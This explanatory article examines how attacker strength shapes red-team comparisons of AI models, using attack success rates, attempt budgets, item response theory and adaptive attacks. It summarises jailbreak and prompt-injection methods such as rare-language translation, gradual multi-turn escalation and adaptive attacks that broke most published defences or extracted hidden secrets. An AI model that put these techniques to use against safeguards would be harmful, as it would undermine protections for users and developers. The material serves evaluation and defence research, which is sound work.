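# How strong should the attacker be when red-teaming is used to compare AI models?

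## What a red-team comparison measures

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out whether an adversary could get it to do things its developer has forbidden, such as helping with a cyberattack or leaking a user's private data. People used to do this by hand, but other language models now do much of the work because they can write thousands of attacks. Developers use the results to compare models. If one model complies with 2% of the requests and another with 20%, they conclude that the first is safer.

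How well a red-team comparison works depends a good deal on how strong the attacker is. Suppose a tester compares two models, A and B, using three attackers that each try 300 harmful requests on each model. The weak attacker succeeds on 1% of requests against A and 2% against B, the middling one on 35% and 55%, and the strong one on 99% and 99.5%. A looks safer every time, but the weak attacker's result is only 3 successes against 6, and the strong attacker's is 297 against 298 or 299. Two identical models could easily produce gaps that small by chance, but would almost never produce the middling attacker's gap of 105 against 165. For the gap to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling a difference from noise, the tester would need about 50 requests per model with the middling attacker, about 1,200 with the weak one and about 2,400 with the strong one.

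### The parts of the test

The attacker is the model, program or person that writes the prompts. The target is the model under test. The attacker works through a fixed set of harmful goals, each describing something the target should refuse. A judge, which can be a model, a fixed rule or a person, decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals on which the attacker succeeds.

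Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) standardised these parts in *HarmBench*. They had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and the results could not sensibly be compared. Their benchmark has 510 harmful behaviours and a trained classifier as the main judge. They used it to run 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the usual figure is a share of goals, not of attacks. Some authors count attacks instead, and the two figures can differ widely. Anthropic gives both in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report on testing published with the model). An automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, and tried to slip in instructions that the model should have ignored.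 With extended thinking switched on, 0.56% of the tries worked, but at least one try worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. The first figure is a per-attempt success rate, and only the second is an ASR in the sense defined above.

The choice of judge can change the result just as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%) for this attack, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the targets and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Published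 attack success rates may therefore not be fairly comparable, and the effect of attacker strength can be isolated only when the goals and the judge stay the same.

### Attempts

The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal. Say a single try succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1−p, and if the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

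1 − (1−p)^k.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 tries, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate, and about 98% after 392, even though the attacker's skill and the target's defences haven't changed. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but their method drew 392 responses for each goal and the rival drew one.

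Repeating requests can raise the measured success rate even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2, an older model from Meta. When the model answered each request once, the stricter judge found no successes. When it answered each request 100 times, the same judge found successes on half of the requests. Some of these successes may be mistakes, because a hundred answers give the judge a hundred chances to make an error, and some of the outputs were incoherent or off the subject.

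The formula assumes that every attempt at every goal has the same chance of success, which isn't true of real attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred. This is probably because some goals are easier to attack than others. If an attack worked 9.4% of the time on half of the goals and never on the rest, its average would still be 4.7%, but the ASR could never exceed 50%, however many attempts were made. The coding test on Claude Opus 5 fits the same pattern. A uniform 0.56% chance per attempt would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios over 200 attempts, but the attacker broke 13, so its successes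 must have been concentrated in a few more vulnerable scenarios.

An attacker that learns from its failures breaks the assumption in the other direction, because its later tries are better than its first. So testers can't safely calculate the ASR at one budget from the ASR at another. They have to run the attack at each budget they want to report, and state the budget next to the result.

### What makes an attacker stronger

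An attacker gets stronger with more attempts, and also by learning from earlier ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that separates these effects by giving one fixed attacker model the same number of queries to the target with and without feedback. Without feedback, every attempt was independent. With feedback, the attacker saw what the target did in response to each attempt before writing the next. ASR was higher with feedback for the same number of queries, and the gap grew as the number of queries rose.

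The attacker's ability also matters. The same team reused scenarios from a 2025 public competition in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it could write only one attack and couldn't test it. It did better when it had access to the target, and GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained specifically as an attacker against a population of defending models, did better still.

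A longer conversation also helps the attacker, because it can start with a legitimate task and introduce the harmful goal gradually. An attacker with access to the target's weights can compute which changes to a prompt push the model towards compliance, instead of guessing. Wallace and colleagues note that such methods often need very many queries and transfer badly to other models. Some attackers have only partial access. GPT-Red, for example, often had access to the probabilities that the target assigned to its words, but never to the weights.

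An attacker's strength has several components, so two attackers can be strong in different ways. Treating strength as a single quantity is a useful simplification.

### Floor and ceiling

A comparison is at the floor when the attack success rate (ASR) is near 0% for all the models, and at the ceiling when it is near 100% for all of them. Both depend on the attacker as well as the models. An attacker that almost always fails against this year's models may have almost always succeeded against models from three years ago.

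Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a good example of a floor. The company tested its own model, Beam, and twelve other open-weight models as agents that use tools to carry out tasks. In the static version, each model picked up a prepared record of work at the point where the next step would be harmful. Eleven of the thirteen complied less than 1% of the time, and eight never did. In the dynamic version, an attacker pursued the harmful goal over as many as 15 turns and adapted to the replies. The rates ranged from 4.4% to 52.7%. Kimi K3 and Inkling 1T, which had tied at 0.0% in the static test, had rates of 7.0% and 37.0%. The attacker probably doesn't account for the whole increase, because the dynamic test was also scored more harshly. One practical step towards the harmful goal could count as a failure even if the model refused later.

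Some authors score safety instead of attack success, which reverses the meanings of "ceiling" and "floor". Anthropic stopped reporting a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming because its models had been "at or near maximum performance" for several releases, which left little to tell them apart. That is the ceiling on a safety scale but the floor in terms of attack success rate (ASR). Wallace and colleagues use both scales in one paper. They report 100% robustness for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 against a set of attacks written by humans, and an ASR below 4% for the same model against GPT-Red. Both are good results for the model, and both lie near the ASR floor.

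When success rates are near zero, a tester can raise them by allowing more attempts. On the benchmark that Anthropic adopted as a replacement, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 5.5% and 2.0%. The tester can also accept the low rates and run many more trials. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a static attack that succeeded 80 times against one model and 17 times against the other, in roughly 50,000 attempts each. That looks like a real difference, but these were attempts, not separate goals, so the evidence is weaker than 50,000 independent trials would give.

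Percentages also make the three results in the opening example look less alike than they are. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

| Attacker | ASR, A and B | Gap in percentage points | Log-odds, A and B | Gap in log-odds |
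|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% and 2% | 1 | −4.60 and −3.89 | 0.70 |
| Middling | 35% and 55% | 20 | −0.62 and 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Strong | 99% and 99.5% | 0.5 | 4.60 and 5.29 | 0.70 |

The gap between A and B in log-odds hardly changes from one attacker to another, because the odds of success against B are roughly double those against A under each attacker. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance to 2%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 99% chance to 99.5%. The same underlying difference between two models therefore makes a large gap in ASR when success rates are near 50% and a tiny one when they are near 0% or 100%, since the curve of probability against log-odds is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

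The example assumes that a stronger attacker moves both models along the curve by about the same amount, which may not be true of real attackers. If B has a weakness that only a clever attacker finds, the gap in log-odds will change with the attacker, and the order of the models could change too.

### Three purposes

People run red-team tests for at least three reasons, and the right attacker for one can be the wrong attacker for another.

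The oldest purpose of red-teaming is to find failures so that the developer can fix them. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to an existence proof, since one real failure shows that the failure is possible, and the tester doesn't need to measure a rate. A stronger attacker is nearly always better for this purpose, and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% is not a problem, because the developer can learn from every successful attack.

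Bounding one model's risk is harder, because the tester wants to argue from attacks that failed. Let q₁ be the chance that the attack succeeds if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the model is acceptably safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that each failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1−q₁)/(1−q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single failed attack cuts those odds to a ninth. If both are 90%, the factor is 1, and the failure is no evidence either way. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore of little use unless the attacker succeeds less often against safe ones.

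Weak attacks can produce too few harmful answers to distinguish one model from another. If 520 fixed prompts produce no harmful answers, that result barely helps determine whether the model's rate of harmful answers is 0.1% or 0.05%. Kaur calculates that it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Kaur also stresses that a harm rate depends on the attack method and the scoring rule as well as the model. A clean result therefore bounds the risk only from attackers like the one in the test, and bounding the risk from a determined adversary requires testing with a comparable attacker.

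In the opening example, the purpose of red-teaming is to rank models. The tester needs a difference between the targets that is larger than the noise, and an attacker much weaker than any real adversary might be enough to reveal one. Much of the disagreement about attacker strength is about whether the resulting ranking would hold against real adversaries.

Some argue that testers should match the attacker to the models so that attack success rates fall in the steep middle of the curve, where each trial narrows the estimate most (test designers call this item information). Others favour the strongest attacker available because real adversaries adapt, and fixed sets of known attacks can give what Anthropic calls "a false sense of security". A third view is that testers should run attackers at many strengths and publish all the results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*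 (2026) supports this view, arguing that the attacker's best case is only one of the threats a defender has to care about.

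## The case for matching the attacker to the models

The argument for matching the attacker to the models comes from educational testing. Examiners learn little about a class if everyone gets every question right or nobody gets any right. The psychometrician Frederic Lord wrote in 1970 that a test works best on an examinee when its questions are "neither too difficult nor too easy for him". *A Live Tailored Testing Comparison Study* quotes this remark to explain why testers began fitting tests to individuals. Lord's *Applications of Item Response Theory To Practical Testing Problems* (1980) has one chapter on how much information a question provides and another on the relative efficiency of two tests.

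Test designers use item response theory to estimate both the ability of examinees and the difficulty of questions from one set of answers. The theory applies to red-teaming with few changes. The target model is the examinee, each pairing of an attacker with a harmful goal is a question, and resisting the attack is the right answer. In each trial, the attacker pursues one goal within the number of attempts the tester has set.

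### The two-parameter model

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, described a model with two numbers for each question. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, and Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, have since applied it to AI safety benchmarks. The probability that a target resists an attack is

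P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the target's robustness and b is the difficulty of the attack, which is higher for a stronger attacker. When θ equals b, the target resists half the time. If a is 1, the target resists 73% of the time when θ is one unit above b and 88% of the time when it is two units above. The attack success rate, p, is 1 − P.

The remaining number, a, is the discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of resisting rises with robustness. The log-odds of resisting are a(θ − b), so two targets that differ by δ in robustness differ by aδ in log-odds. The three attackers in the opening example produced similar log-odds gaps between A and B, so in this model they had nearly the same discrimination, although their difficulties were very different.

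The scale has no natural zero, since adding 5 to every θ and every b changes nothing. Birnbaum points out that with a single question, the tester can choose the shape of the curve as a matter of definition. The model can be proved wrong only once there is a second question, because the same θ values then have to predict those results too. A tester with one attacker therefore can't check whether "robustness" is a single thing.

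The model also assumes that trials are independent once the target's robustness, θ, is known. Knowing that a target resisted one attack should then not help predict how it will do against the next.

### Why the middle is best

Suppose an attacker makes n trials against one target, all with the same a and b. The share that the target resists is an estimate of P, with a standard error of √(P(1−P)/n). The tester wants to know θ, though, so this error has to be converted. Where the curve is steep, a small error in P means a small error in θ. Where it's flat, the same error in P covers a wide range of θ. The slope of the curve is aP(1−P), and dividing by it gives

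SE(θ) = √(P(1−P)/n) / (aP(1−P)) = 1/√(n × a²P(1−P)).

Information is the inverse square of this standard error. The n trials together provide n × a²P(1−P), so each one provides

I = a²P(1−P).

P(1−P) equals ¼ − (P − ½)², so it is largest when P is one half. An attacker with a = 1 then provides 0.25 units of information per trial. P(1−P) is the same as p(1−p), so the tester can count either successes or refusals.

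Two targets are easier to tell apart around 50% than around 99%, even though a measured percentage is noisiest at 50%. With 100 trials, its standard error is 5 points at 50% and only 1 point at 99%. But two targets 0.6 apart in log-odds differ by about 15 percentage points around 50%, and by about 0.6 of a point around 99%. Because the difference is 25 times smaller around 99% and the noise is only 5 times smaller, the tester needs about 25 times as many trials there.

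For questions with equal discrimination, ten perfectly matched ones provide as much information as 28 that the examinee gets right about 90% of the time, or 254 that the examinee gets right about 99% of the time, according to Wright and Stone's *The Standard Error of a Measure* (1999). The match doesn't have to be exact. A trial provides at least 84% of the maximum information when the success rate is between 30% and 70%, and at least 64% when it is between 20% and 80%.

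The attacker and target have to be well matched on individual goals, so an average ASR of 50% isn't enough. An attacker that succeeds 5% of the time on half of the goals and 95% of the time on the rest has an average ASR of 50%, but each trial provides only 0.0475 units of information, about a fifth of the maximum. If it always succeeds on half of the goals and never on the rest, the trials provide none.

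Safety benchmarks contain many questions that are badly matched to the models being tested. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts in the Anthropic Red Team benchmark. They report that their fitted statistical model still spreads these 67 between 1.19 and 6.06 on the robustness scale. Some of that separation is probably real, but converting scores to log-odds stretches the ends of the scale without adding any data. On this 1,000-prompt benchmark, a model that fails one prompt and a model that fails three are about 1.1 apart in log-odds, and two identical models could easily differ that much by chance.

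### How many trials a comparison needs

The same reasoning gives the number of trials needed to tell two targets apart. Let d be the gap between them in log-odds, and let p be an ASR about midway between theirs. After n trials on each target, each estimate of the log-odds has a variance of about 1/(np(1−p)). Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the variances of two independent estimates add when comparing models, so the standard error of the estimated gap is about √(2/(np(1−p))).

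A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the estimated gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that size, chance would push the estimate below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the true gap has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

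n = 2 × 2.80² / (d²p(1−p)) ≈ 15.7 / (d²p(1−p)) trials for each target.

To detect a gap of 0.6, the difference between ASRs of about 43% and 57%, the tester needs about 174 trials per target when the ASR is near 50%, about 485 at 90%, and about 4,400 at 99%. The formula is symmetrical, so an ASR of 1% also requires about 4,400. In the opening example, the 50 requests for the middling attacker were enough for an expected gap of two standard errors, which gives only about an even chance of detecting the difference. For 80% power, the tester would need about 95.

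The formula uses a single p for both targets, so it works best for small gaps. For a gap of 2 in log-odds around an ASR of 99%, it gives about 400 trials per target, but the attacker would then fail around eleven times against the more robust target and only once or twice against the other. That is too few failures for the normal approximation behind the formula. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that offers simulation as an alternative to this kind of approximation.

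The formula also assumes independent trials, but red-team trials are often related. Results are linked when ten trials use rewordings of one harmful goal, or when an attacker carries lessons from one goal to the next. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large when it accounted for related questions. The number of trials needed grows with the square of the standard error, so a tester who ignored a difference that large would need about nine times as many trials as planned to reach the intended precision. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

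Using the same goals for both targets usually reduces the number of trials needed to compare them. Some goals are hard to achieve against any model, and some are easy against all of them. Subtracting one target's result from the other's on each goal cancels out this shared variation. When the two targets' results have similar variances and a correlation of r, the number of trials needed is 1 − r times what it would be with different goals for each target.

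Using the same goals for both targets can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. In the earlier example, the attacker succeeds about 5% of the time on half of the goals and 95% on the rest. If the two targets are 0.6 apart in log-odds on every goal, their overall ASRs differ by only about 3 percentage points. The tester would need about 4,800 trials per target with a separate random set of goals for each, but only about 920 with the same goals, because the correlation is about 0.81. That is still more than five times the 174 needed when every goal is well matched. If all the goals were equally difficult, using the same ones would not reduce the number of trials, because there would be no shared variation to remove.

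Repeating the whole attack on the same goals can also reduce the noise, but only the part that comes from the attacker and target behaving differently each time. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the variance of a model's average score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs cuts it by more than two-thirds. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from varying answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Repeated runs may therefore be worthwhile when new goals are hard to write, as long as the tester doesn't count them as new goals.

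### When a stronger attacker helps

A stronger attacker raises the ASR. If discrimination stays the same, each trial provides more information as the ASR rises from the floor to 50%, and less as it rises from there to the ceiling. If discrimination changes from a₀ to a₁ while the ASR goes from p₀ to p₁, the stronger attacker is more informative exactly when

(a₁/a₀)² > p₀(1−p₀) / (p₁(1−p₁)).

When the attack success rate (ASR) is below 50%, a stronger attacker with the same discrimination helps as long as it brings the ASR closer to 50%. Going from 10% to 70% is therefore an improvement, but going from 10% to 95% is not. Once the ASR is above 50%, a stronger attacker helps only if its discrimination is also higher.

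| ASR | Information per trial if a = 1 | Discrimination needed to match a = 1 at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| 85% | 0.13 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1.67 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 2.29 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 5.03 |

Suppose a stronger attacker raises discrimination from 1 to 1.5. If it also raises the ASR from 50% to 90%, information falls from 0.25 to 1.5² × 0.09, or 0.20. If the ASR rises only to 85%, information rises to 0.29. The two attackers give equal information when the stronger one's ASR is about 87%. Telling apart two targets that differ by 0.6 in robustness takes about 174 trials per target with the original attacker. With the stronger one, it takes about 215 at an ASR of 90% and about 152 at 85%.

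Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models, and found that discrimination varied by a factor of about ten between the questions in every benchmark. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so at equal difficulty the most discriminating questions can give about a hundred times as much information as the least discriminating. But most of these questions were fixed prompts, so their spread doesn't show whether discrimination tends to rise with an attacker's strength. That has to be judged from the measured curves of real attackers.

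A stronger attacker could be better or worse at telling models apart. A weak attacker that often writes muddled prompts will fail for reasons unrelated to the target, which flattens the curve of its success rate against the target's robustness. A more competent attacker would remove some of that noise. But an attacker might also become stronger by finding one trick that works on every model whose developer hasn't fixed it. Its curve would then be almost a vertical step, which Birnbaum treats as the limiting case of very high discrimination. A test question with a step curve perfectly separates examinees above its difficulty, b, from those below it, but can't separate two on the same side. Similarly, if neither model A's developer nor model B's has fixed the weakness, the trick works on both models every time and can't show which is more robust.

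Discrimination is also hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked them in the other. With a standard fit, the chosen questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A tester who tries several attackers on a handful of models and keeps the one that seems to separate them best will probably overrate it in the same way. ASR is the safer guide because it is much easier to measure.

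### Several attackers

When a tester uses more than one attacker, the information adds up. If attacker j makes nⱼ trials, the total for a target with robustness θ is

I(θ) = Σ nⱼaⱼ²Pⱼ(1−Pⱼ), and SE(θ) = 1/√I(θ).

For example, 100 trials at an ASR of 50% with a = 1 provide 25 units of information and a standard error of 0.20. Samejima used the same target in a simulated exam in *A Use of the Information Function in Tailored Testing*, choosing questions for each examinee until the total information reached 25. The standard error formula is an approximation that improves as information accumulates, and it worked fairly well in her simulations at totals of around 12 to 25.

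The total depends on θ, so one set of attackers can measure some targets well and others badly. Consider three targets with robustness −3, 0 and 3, and enough money for 300 trials on each. The tester could use one attacker with b = 0, or make 100 trials with each of three attackers at −3, 0 and 3. With a = 1 throughout, the standard errors are:

| Target's robustness | One attacker at 0 | Attackers at −3, 0 and 3 |
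|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The mixed set is better for the two outer targets and worse for the middle one. Lord (1952) stated this trade-off in general form in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*. When questions discriminate equally well, a test of varied difficulty separates examinees near any one level less well than a test whose questions all suit that level.

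A single attacker at 0 is enough to rank three targets this far apart. It would succeed about 95%, 50% and 5% of the time, so a few dozen trials would settle the order. A tester needs several attackers when models are close together at both ends of the scale. Suppose two models lie near −3 and two near 3, with a gap of 0.6 inside each pair. The attacker at 0 would easily separate the weak pair from the robust pair, but it would need about 965 trials per target to separate the two models in either pair. An attacker matched to the pair would need 174. If the tester doesn't know where the models lie, early results can guide the choice of later attackers.

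When a developer has set a minimum level of robustness for release, the attacker should instead be most informative near that minimum, because the decision is difficult only for models close to it. Samejima shows that the number of trials needed rises sharply there. To place a model on the correct side with about 97.7% confidence, the tester needs a standard error of half the model's distance from the minimum. With a perfectly matched attacker and a = 1, that takes 64 trials if the model is 0.5 away and 1,600 if it is 0.1 away, and no finite number is enough if the model is exactly at the minimum.

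Even a tester who cares only about precision has a reason to include some badly matched attackers. Wright and Stone note that if an examinee has an even chance on every question, no single answer can be surprising, so the tester can't spot answers that don't fit the statistical model. They recommend adding some questions about two units easier and two units harder than the examinee's expected level. In red-teaming, the most useful surprise would be a weak attacker repeatedly beating a target that resists much stronger ones, which would suggest a specific weakness that a single robustness score would not show.

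### Precise, but about what?

The formula for information depends only on a and P, and neither reflects whether anyone would use the attack. The most informative attacker may therefore not be the one that matters in practice.

Supporters of matching reply that, in the two-parameter model, the target with the higher θ is more likely to resist every attacker, as long as a is positive. If target A does better than target B against a middling attacker, it must also do better against a strong one, even if both ASRs are too close to 100% to measure the difference. The tester can therefore use an attacker that separates the models with little testing and apply the ranking to the attacker that people fear.

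The reply works only if a single θ governs how a target responds to all the attackers. Spagliardi and colleagues doubt that safety is a single trait, since a model might refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Some of the benchmarks measured truthfulness or needless refusals, so a single factor was unlikely to explain everything. But HarmBench and AdvBench fell under different factors even though both test whether models refuse harmful requests. The judges may be part of the reason, since AdvBench and the benchmark grouped with it were the only two whose judges matched text.

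Matching can also mislead when the ranking is right. In the opening example, a customer who sees only the middling attacker's results might choose A and assume that it resists most attacks. If the customer's real adversaries resemble the strong attacker, which nearly always succeeds against both models, A offers almost no protection, and more trials with the middling attacker wouldn't reveal this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly warn, about their own shortened tests, that reproducing a benchmark's scores with fewer questions doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

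## The case for using the strongest attacker available

Security researchers care whether a determined attacker can break a model. One success is enough, because the attacker can then reuse or publish the method, however many weaker attempts failed before. A ranking based on weak attacks may therefore not measure how well models resist a determined attacker. On this view, testers should use the strongest attacker they can get and, if it beats every model, report that none of them is secure.

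### The standard for image classifiers

This way of testing AI systems developed in research on image classifiers. Changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers published many defences against these altered images, and other researchers soon broke most of them.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advised testing every defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat that particular defence by someone who knows how it works. They considered tests without adaptation "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were built to beat existing defences and may fail against a new one in ways that an informed attacker could fix. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already proposed that adaptive attacks should be restricted only by the threat model,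 which states the limits on what the attacker knows and can do. Designers seem to find it hard to attack their own defences this way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents new attacks on thirteen defences, even though designers had already begun to run adaptive tests themselves.

Carlini and colleagues also give a reason to test the worst case even if nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who searches deliberately might find one quickly.

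No single attack is the strongest against every model, so using the strongest attacker in practice means running several different attacks and counting an example as broken if any of them works.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned this into a standard test called AutoAttack, which they proposed as a minimum for any new defence. It runs the same four attacks, with fixed settings, on every model and measures robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original papers, and the drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

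The stronger test also changed which models looked best. In a comparison of 25 models on small photographs, the two with the highest published scores, 68.7% and 66.9%, ranked 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack, with 36.5% and 26.9%. Each paper had used its own attacks, which could explain some of the change in ranking. But the ranking also changed when all 25 models faced the same attacks. One model ranked first against a single component of AutoAttack, with 89.5%, and last against the full set, with 0%.

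The models' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0% to 59.5%. Some models kept part of their accuracy because the rules limited how far the attacker could alter an image. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Without a limit, an attacker could turn every picture solid grey and every classifier would fail. For tests with no limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how large a change the attack needed, since the success rate should always be 100%.

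In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard of more than 120 evaluations, with fixed limits on how much an attack could change an image. They excluded some designs that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, and they invited adaptive attacks on the rest. But *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the usual limit allows unrealistically strong attacks, because simple detectors can spot nearly all of the altered images.

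Choosing how strong the attacker should be is harder for language models than for image models. An attacker can write anything, so there is no obvious equivalent of the limit on pixel changes used with images. *Position* (2025) argues that security problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older image problems. A tester can cap the attacker's attempts, time or computing power, but has to justify the cap.

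### Twelve defences that failed

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere thought the field had forgotten these lessons when it moved on to language models. Their 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

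Two of these defences show what a weak test can hide. On a prompt-injection benchmark with fixed attacks, the ASR was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks raised these figures to above 95% and 96%. A customer who chose between the defences using the fixed-attack results would have been comparing how well each one blocked known attacks. The adaptive-attack results are nearly the same for both defences, but they are more useful to the customer because they show that neither would stop a capable attacker.

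Human attackers can be stronger than automated ones. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%.

Nasr and colleagues did not set out to rank the defences, though. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one and used different benchmarks for different defences, so they warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable. They also assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Showing that a defence can be broken is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a customer deciding what to deploy may still care whether breaking it takes a minute or takes an expert a week.

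When an attack fully succeeds against every model, the effort it needs can sometimes still separate them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that extracted all the hidden secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It finished within 10 rounds against Gemini and GPT-5.4 but took longer against Claude. Counting rounds is similar to measuring how much an image must be changed to fool a classifier. The test used only three secrets, so it is weak evidence that Claude is harder to attack in general.

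Adaptive attacks can also separate defences that all score near zero against fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, five of them kept the ASR of fixed attacks near zero, but an adaptive attacker got past all of these except Progent. Against PIGuard, the ASR rose from 0% to 28.0%. The attacker had a small budget and could see only whether each attack worked, so a better-equipped one might succeed more often. Nasr and colleagues had reached an ASR of 71% against PIGuard, though in a different set-up.

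*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller rise. On one small open-weight model, the success rate of the best attack against each defence, averaged across several defences, was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model, the increase was 11.5 points. Some of the increase on both models may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. The researchers' own defence kept each of six adaptive attacks below 10% on both models, so adaptation alone doesn't guarantee a success rate near 100%.

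### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

Kaur shows that surviving the strongest available attacker may be very weak evidence that a model is safe. A failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1−q₁)/(1−q₀), where q₁ is the attack's chance of success against an unsafe model and q₀ is its chance against an acceptably safe one.

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. Taking the logarithm to base 2 and ignoring the sign gives

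κ = |log₂[(1−q₁)/(1−q₀)]|.

Independent failures multiply the odds again and again, so their bits add up, and n of them provide nκ bits. Kaur compares attackers that all succeed against 90% of unsafe models:

| Success against unsafe models, q₁ | Success against safe models, q₀ | A failure multiplies the odds by | Evidence per failure, κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1/9 | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 2/3 | 0.58 bits |
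| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0 bits |

These rates are illustrative, not measurements of real attackers. If q₀ is 10%, one failed attack is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 harmless answers to fixed prompts that elicit harm from unsafe models 0.1% of the time and from safe ones 0.05% of the time. Five failed attacks with q₀ at 85% are less evidence than one with q₀ at 10%.

To estimate q₁, the tester needs to try the attack on a positive control, meaning a model known to be unsafe. Carlini and colleagues similarly advise testing any new attack on defences known to be broken. Without such a check, a failure may show only that the attack doesn't work. *RAISED* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on a new defence in which the attacking program never received a signal it could learn from. The researchers left the result out of their claims because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive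 robustness".

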